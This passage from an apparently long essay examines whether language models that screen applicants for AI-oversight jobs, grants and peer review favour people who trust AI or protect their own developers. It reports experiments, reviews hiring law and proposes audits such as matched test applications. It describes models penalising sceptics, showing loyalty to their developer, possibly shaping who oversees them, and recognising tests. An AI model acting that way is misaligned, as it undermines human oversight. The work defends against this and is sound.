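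Inflated salary estimates could also affect which employer people choose. If a model overestimates the pay of a "machine learning engineer" by 10% but not that of a "policy officer" at an AI regulator, the regulator's job will seem worse paid by comparison than it is. The experiment did not test that comparison, but it showed that a job title alone can change the estimate.

Advice from models might also shift the applicant pool towards people who trust AI systems, because it reaches only people willing to ask a model about their career. Suppose a fellowship would normally get 1,000 applicants, half of whom trust AI systems, and such advice brings in another 100 who do. The share of applicants who trust AI systems would rise from 50% to about 55% before selection began. An audit that compares matched applications would miss this change because it has no data on people who never applied.

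### How models rate people who are wary of AI

The closest test of how models treat critics of AI concerns ordinary jobs. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, took 566 real résumés that did not mention AI and had a model rewrite the opening paragraph of each in four ways:

- The trusting version expressed strong confidence in AI and supported its wider use.
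- The sceptical version showed familiarity with AI but stressed checking its output and leaving decisions to people.
- The neutral version described practical use of AI without a view on whether to trust it.
- The fourth version did not mention AI and stressed communication and reliability.

Seven models then compared versions of the same résumé, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the other version beat the sceptical one, minus how often it lost, in percentage points:

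| Judge | Trusting | Neutral | No mention of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 46 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 79 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 62 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 81 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 72 | 62 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 72 | 21 |

The sceptical version lost more often than it won in every case. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a candidate would have done much better to leave AI out than to write about checking its work. The trusting version did not consistently beat the neutral one, with results ranging from a 37-point preference for the trusting version in GPT-4o to a 34-point preference for the neutral version in Gemini 3 Flash.

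This matters for oversight because the sceptical paragraph resembles what a good candidate for an auditing job might write. But the résumés came from people in many occupations, including chefs and fitness workers. A chef who opens with a paragraph about human control of AI has less room to write about cooking, so a judge could reasonably prefer another version. For a job testing AI systems, the same paragraph would be relevant experience, and the penalty might shrink or reverse. The effect was also small compared with that of real differences in qualifications when the models compared different candidates.

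Asking a model to disregard attitudes towards AI can backfire. Mao and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore enthusiasm or scepticism about AI unless it showed competence relevant to the job. The model's preference for the trusting version over the sceptical one fell from 81 to 59 points, but its preference for the version without AI rose from 13 to 82.

They also simulated company boards to see what such hiring might lead to. Trusting boards approved 86.5% of proposals that contained a serious flaw, while sceptical boards approved 14.9%. Both approved nearly all the sound ones. But every board member was GPT-4o following a written persona, and the sceptical persona stressed verification, so the result mainly shows that GPT-4o followed its instructions. It can't show how much worse a real safety team would become if it hired more people who trust AI.

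An older, informal test used material closer to oversight work and found no penalty. It added publications on AI governance to a résumé and changed their titles to sound more favourable to AI, for instance replacing "AI misuse" with "AI overregulation". Scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did not change detectably, even when the résumé explicitly stated the applicant's attitude to AI. The two results may differ because of the models or the scoring. Mao and colleagues used direct comparisons because models often give real résumés uniformly high scores, which can hide a preference.

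No published experiment appears to have tested how models rate safety advocates who apply for jobs in AI oversight.

### Criticism of a model's own developer

An applicant for a job overseeing AI may have spent years documenting one AI company's failures. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested how models respond to that kind of criticism, but not how they respond to the people who make it. The study used 25 kinds of prompt to have 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models graded how favourable each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5.

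Partiality here means the extra favour a model shows its own developer, after allowing for differences between stories, models, prompts and graders. The score would be 1 if a model always gave its own company the best possible treatment and the others the worst. It was 0.148 for xAI's models, 0.082 for DeepSeek's, 0.047 for Anthropic's and 0.036 for OpenAI's. On the graders' scale, that is about 0.6 points for xAI and 0.2 for Anthropic. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant partiality.

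This is firmer evidence than Anthropic's anecdotal report of such a leaning. If the habit carried over to hiring, a Claude model might give an applicant less credit for exposing a fault at Anthropic than for exposing a similar one at Google. That is only an inference, and one result counts against it. When the same companies' models graded answers, they did not favour those from their own company's models, though they weren't told which model had written each one.

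Finke and Casper consider three possible causes. A company may have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation, or it may have done so by accident, for instance by training them on its employees' writing. A model might also have developed this aim by itself. These causes match the three ways a model could change who oversees it, but the experiment doesn't show which is responsible. At each of the four companies with a significant result, the newest model was the least partial. Developers may be correcting the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

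## Safeguards for hiring, grants and peer review

The law would give little help to an institution that suspected its screening model of favouring certain views about AI. Hiring laws are mainly meant to prevent discrimination by traits such as race, sex and disability, and several of the newest have not yet taken effect:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties when software helps select applicants |
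|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Recruitment duties start on 2 December 2027 | Manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | In force | Limits on decisions made entirely by software |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice to applicants |
| California civil rights rules | In force | No discrimination by protected traits, records kept for four years |
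| California privacy rules | Existing users have until 1 January 2027 | Notice before use, and a right to opt out with exceptions |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | AI provisions in force | Notice, and no discriminatory use of AI |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Notice, explanation of rejections, human review on request |

### European hiring law

The EU AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A product already on the market when the requirements start can stay exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing its language model would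 probably count as a significant change, though a vendor might argue otherwise.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff at an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist. They found that when a tool is built on another company's model, the seller is responsible for complying with the Act but may be unable to get the necessary technical information from the model's developer. The employer who buys the tool then has even less information.

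ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* notes that data protection law covers recruitment decisions made exclusively by software. This rule might apply to a fellowship that lets a model reject applications no person has read, but probably not to one that uses a model only for advice.

EU law comes closest to covering AI tools that favour certain views on AI. The AI Act is meant to protect the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination based on political or any other opinion. A vendor assessing risks to those rights might therefore have to check whether its tool penalises people for their opinions. But the Act doesn't specifically mention views on AI, and its entry on recruitment doesn't mention grant proposals or conference papers.

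### Hiring laws in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144 has the most specific testing requirements. Each year an independent auditor must compare selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the law requires no action if the audit finds a disparity, although other discrimination laws still apply. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls these "disparate impact" audits instead of bias audits, because they measure one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups. They don't compare rates by applicants' views on AI, so a model that rejected everyone who wanted to stop AI training could pass.

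New York City's AI hiring law may not require an audit of a model that only advises. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies if an employer relies on a tool exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment followed biased advice closely while making every decision themselves, so the law could fail to cover a model that strongly influences hiring decisions.

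Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller called it "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 in the same set. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

An automated system may break California law if it harms applicants because of a protected trait, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025) gives race, age, religious creed, national origin, gender and disability as examples. Views on AI are not among these examples, but employers must keep data from automated decisions for at least four years, so an investigator could later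 look for a bias that nobody suspected at the time. Illinois has had a similar ban on discriminatory use since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

California's privacy rules add a right to opt out. The law firm Akin says that businesses already using automated systems for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, a business can refuse an opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, or if it uses the tool only to assess ability for certain hiring decisions, without unlawful discrimination. The state's newest law on automated decisions at work, described in Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), covers discipline and dismissal, so it would not help a rejected applicant.

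DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Colorado dropped its planned duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and replaced it with a narrower law. Under the new law, described in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an institution must explain the software's role within 30 days of a rejection, and the applicant can ask a person to reconsider. The law covers education as well as employment, so it is more likely to apply to a fellowship. Developers must also tell institutions about material updates, which is useful because a new model may introduce new bias.

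### Rules at funders and conferences

Public research funders have mostly restricted what their reviewers may do with AI. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. That year the US National Science Foundation barred its reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it had not approved, and encouraged applicants to disclose their own use of AI. UK Research and Innovation told assessors in 2024 not to use generative AI in their assessments. The European Research Council said in 2023 that applicants who get help from AI remain fully responsible for their proposals. These funders may have changed their rules since.

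Rules against using AI to review grant proposals mainly protect confidentiality. They would prevent a biased model from grading proposals if reviewers obeyed them, but they don't help anyone detect a bias. They also don't apply to the private funders that provide much of the money for AI safety.

Conferences disagree about how far reviewers may use models. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares their policies. ICLR allowed reviewers to use models to write reviews in 2026 and itself used one to screen papers before review. AAAI supplied an AI review alongside the human ones. ICML let authors choose between a ban and limited use, while NeurIPS prohibited models for the main reviewing tasks in 2025. None of these policies requires the conference to check whether models score papers differently depending on a paper's subject or viewpoint.

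Bans are hard to enforce. ICML put hidden watermarks in its PDFs to catch reviewers who gave the files to a model, and flagged about 1% of all reviews for breaking the ban. Over a fifth of the reviewers under the ban admitted in the anonymous survey to using a model, so the watermarks probably caught only a minority of those who broke it.

### What a programme's own results can reveal

A programme could look for a tilt in its own records. Take the earlier example of 2,000 applicants, half of them from a disfavoured group, competing for 200 places. A fair process should give that group about 50% of the places if its members are equally good, but a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations cuts its share to 41%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is

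√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

The nine-point gap is about two and a half standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in only about one of every 90 fair rounds. But results vary, so a round with a real penalty of this size would reach the usual threshold of statistical significance only about seven times in ten.

A smaller programme would usually miss the same bias. If it picked 20 people from 200 applicants, the standard error would be 11 points, larger than the gap. The programme would detect the penalty in about one round in ten, and would need about ten rounds to gather as much evidence as the larger programme gets in one. By then it would probably have changed its model several times.

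Neither programme could detect the bias without recording the trait. It needs to record the trait for every applicant, because a 41% share of the places is suspicious only if the disfavoured group made up a larger share of the applicants. Errors in the record also hide the bias. If the programme guessed people's views from their essays and misclassified a fifth of each group, the disfavoured group would appear to have 44.6% of the places, a gap of only one and a half standard errors. New York's rules forbid auditors from using inferred data on race or sex.

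Comparing all applicants' scores is a more sensitive test than counting who was selected. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between average scores is about 0.045 standard deviations, so a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations would be clear, at about 4.5 standard errors. In the programme with 200 applicants, the same penalty would be only 1.4 standard errors.

Even a large gap in scores doesn't prove bias, since the groups may differ in quality. For example, people who want to stop AI training might have less experience running experiments, and a fair judge of that skill would then give them lower scores.

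### Matched test applications

Matched test applications avoid this problem because both versions describe the same person. If the difference between the two scores varies by half a standard deviation from pair to pair, as assumed in the earlier figures for such an audit, the standard error with 50 pairs is 0.5/√50, or 0.07. A penalty of 0.2 standard deviations is nearly three times that. A hundred gradings would therefore provide slightly stronger evidence of a penalty than the list of successful applicants from a round of 2,000, and would also show that the opinion caused the gap. A small programme can run the same test, because the number of real applicants doesn't matter.

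The programme could run this audit separately or add the test applications to its real queue. Adding them to the queue also tests the surrounding software, such as a step that shortens long essays or a formula that combines grades. The programme should remove the test applications before they take up mentors' time or places that real applicants need.

The test can reveal only biases that someone thought to look for. A test that varied opinions on pausing AI would not reveal a penalty for former employees of a particular company. The model might also recognise the test, as models often did in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit when given four identical résumés together. Submitting each version separately, among real applications, makes the test harder to recognise.

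### Hiding authorship and changing the judge

An institution can delete names, universities and statements about AI use before a model reads an application. It could also have another model rewrite every application in one style, which reduced self-preference in one experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues. But rewriting has other effects. Baumann and colleagues gave a model the source text of a paper and an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper without improving the science. AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points, and the rewritten papers became more alike.

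If an institution rewrote every application and all the scores rose equally, the ranking wouldn't change. But the rewriting could add claims the applicant never made, or remove qualifications that show good judgement. It would also leave opinions in place, because they are part of the content. A simpler measure is to have the model grade research skill without seeing the applicant's answers about AI risk. A research proposal would still reveal some opinions, but fewer could influence the grade.

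An institution can also grade each text under two authorship labels and average the scores. This reduces label bias but not a preference for prose that sounds like a model's. Real applicants disclose AI use in their own words, and a judge might react differently to those than to the labels.

Another rule would prevent any model from screening the people who will evaluate it. A team that tests Claude could screen its applicants with another company's model. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, including any tendency Claude has to favour Anthropic. It would not remove biases that models from different companies share, and a competitor's model might favour its own developer.

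The rule is also hard for a general fellowship to follow, because its fellows go on to study models from all the leading companies. The fellowship could use a model that none of its hosts study, but that model might screen applicants less accurately. A programme that buys a ready-made screening product may not know which model the product uses.

### Why a vote keeps a shared bias

A vote among models from different developers works well against a fault that only one model has. If someone planted a preference in one company's model, two unaffected models could outvote it. If one model scored a writing style too high and another scored it too low, the two errors would tend to cancel.

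The vote fails if all the models lean the same way. Suppose two applicants are equally good, but each model has a 60% chance of choosing the one who trusts AI. If the models' random errors are independent, the majority decision is more biased than any single model:

| Models voting | Chance that the applicant who trusts AI wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 9 | 73% |

Suppose three models share a preference for one of two applicants, and each independently picks that applicant 60% of the time. A majority vote picks the same applicant about 65% of the time, because all three models choose them in 22% of cases (0.6³) and exactly two do in 43% (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The vote strengthens the effect of the shared preference because it removes many of the random errors that sometimes help the other applicant. Averaging scores has a similar effect. If every model subtracts 0.2 points from an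 applicant's score, the average also falls by 0.2, and the penalty has more influence on the ranking because averaged scores contain less noise.

Contreras notes that the usual precautions of using panels, checking agreement between judges and reversing the order of answers all reduce variation among judges but not the biases they share. The study's panel had models from three companies, and none rated models from its own developer. On one quality, roughly how adaptable and engaging a model is, models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of 0.53 with the panel's ratings but only 0.18 with people's. That difference came from one test on 25 models and was barely statistically significant. If the difference is real, a company could confirm one model's claims with other models and still reach a conclusion that people would reject.

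Agreement among AI models is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share standards that people don't hold. In an experiment by Baumann and colleagues on 60 papers submitted to ICLR, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. Shared standards could produce this result, but so could excellent AI reviewers, since good judges should agree with one another and inconsistency among human reviewers would lower the correlation with human scores.

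A matched test can still detect a shared bias, because it compares two versions of an application instead of comparing models with each other. Adding human judges can help too, if their biases differ from the models'.

### Reading rejections and drawing lots

Nobody sees how good the rejected candidates were, which is known as the selective labels problem. The most direct remedy is to have people read a random sample of rejected applications. Suppose a model rejects 1,800 applicants, and a careful reader would have wanted 36 of them (2%). A random sample of 100 would include two of those 36 on average, with about an 87% chance of including at least one.

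If readers found no wrongly rejected applicants in the sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 54 people, which is a lot for a programme with 200 places. The sample would also be too small to show which kinds of applicants the model underrated. Readers should see the rejected applications mixed with successful ones and without scores, because otherwise they may just confirm the model's decisions.

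The programme could also admit some borderline candidates at random. In the running example, it might accept the 100 highest scorers and draw the other 100 by lot from the next 200. The disfavoured group would still get about 83 places, because the same penalty affects who gets into the draw.

With a lottery, the programme would see how people just below the old cutoff perform, and could compare fellows from the two groups who had similar scores. If the penalty was undeserved, fellows from the disfavoured group should do slightly better, since they had to be better to get the same score. But mentors' ratings are erratic and the difference would be small, so the programme would probably need results from several rounds. A lottery would also give some stronger applicants' places to slightly weaker ones.

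### Records, disclosure, appeals and independence

A programme should keep the exact model version, prompt, rubric and raw output for each applicant, because nobody can investigate an old decision without knowing which model made it and what instructions it had. Before switching to a new model, the programme could also rerun past applications through it and see who would have fared differently. If a model runs only on a developer's servers, the programme can't run new applications through the old version once the developer withdraws it. Someone also has to analyse the records to find any bias.

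Applicants could reasonably expect to be told that a model will grade them, what it will assess and which model it is. This would also let outsiders notice when several programmes depend on the same model. But naming the model makes the screen easier to game, because applicants can revise an application until that model gives it a high score. Baumann and colleagues raised papers' scores with one simple request for a rewrite, and they point out that no conference's current rules forbid this kind of rewriting.

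Appeals are better at correcting individual mistakes than slight biases. An applicant rejected because of a 0.2-point penalty can't see the penalty, and has no more reason to complain than anyone else near the cutoff. People with confidence and spare time are also more likely to appeal, so reviewing only appeals would give a less representative picture than reviewing a random sample of decisions.

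Independence matters most where someone might have deliberately biased the selection. New York's law, a possible model, bars auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. A fellowship that prepares people to oversee AI companies could apply the same test to whoever writes its rubric and runs its screening, with those companies in place of the employer and vendor.

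In such a small field, this would disqualify many of the people who know what makes a good applicant. A compromise is to let them write the rubric and have someone independent choose the model, run the matched tests and keep the results.

### What the checks cost

If a person took ten minutes over each application, reading all 2,000 would take about 333 hours. Reading 100 rejected ones would take about 17 hours, or twice that in total if two people read each one independently. Most of the time spent on matched tests goes into writing convincing applications, because grading them is quick.

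Recording applicants' views puts their privacy at risk. A list of who wants to stop AI training could harm the people on it if it leaked or a future employer obtained it. The list could also be used to select applicants by their views. EU data protection law specially protects political opinions, which may well include views on AI regulation. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments widened the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias.

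A programme can limit the danger by asking about views separately, having someone outside the selection team hold the answers, and deleting them after calculating the totals. Relying on matched tests can avoid most of the danger, because the opinions in them belong to invented people.

### The case for careful use and the case against automated review

Dropping the model would not guarantee a fair selection, since human employers have favoured applicants with White-sounding names, conference committees often disagree, and hiring in AI safety relies on personal recommendations. If a fellowship with 2,000 applicants stopped using a model without hiring more readers, its staff would have to spend less time on each application or rely more on names they recognised.

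A model can give every applicant at least one full reading against the same rubric, including people who know nobody in the field. It is also easier to test than a committee, because it can grade a second version of an application with no memory of the first. If the institution finds that the model unfairly penalizes one version, it can change the instructions and repeat the test the same afternoon.

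The institution gains these advantages only if it runs the tests. A model's consistency makes its bias easy to measure, but it also means that an undetected bias affects every applicant the same way, whereas the biases of many human readers may partly offset one another.

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write peer reviews. They set two minimum conditions for automated review: it should preserve the variety of expert opinion, and authors should not be able to raise their scores without improving the science. They found that current systems fail both conditions. Their experiment with rewritten papers is strong evidence that current systems fail the second.

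The evidence on the variety of reviews is more mixed. Among 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, those written entirely by AI were about 4% more similar to one another than the other reviews were, by a measure that compares the meaning and language of texts. The difference was larger in the experiment on 60 papers, where AI reviews of the same paper were 8.7% more alike than human ones. AI reviewers also reused stock questions. Claude used "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews each appeared for fewer than 1%. Similar wording doesn't prove similar judgement, but the gap in similarity grew when the researchers looked only at criticisms and questions.

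Human scores predicted the conference's decisions better than scores from AI-written reviews did (AUC 0.82 versus 0.71) on 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because area chairs may have given the human reviews more weight, and the human scores were probably averaged over more reviews per paper.

The argument applies mainly to reviews that a model writes by itself. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that participants at AAAI preferred its AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and make technical errors. A conference could use a model to look for mistakes and leave people to judge a paper's importance. A fellowship or funder could similarly let the model check facts and eligibility, but have a person read any application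 before it is rejected on merit. That takes more staff time, but the model could no longer exclude a strong applicant whose application nobody had read.
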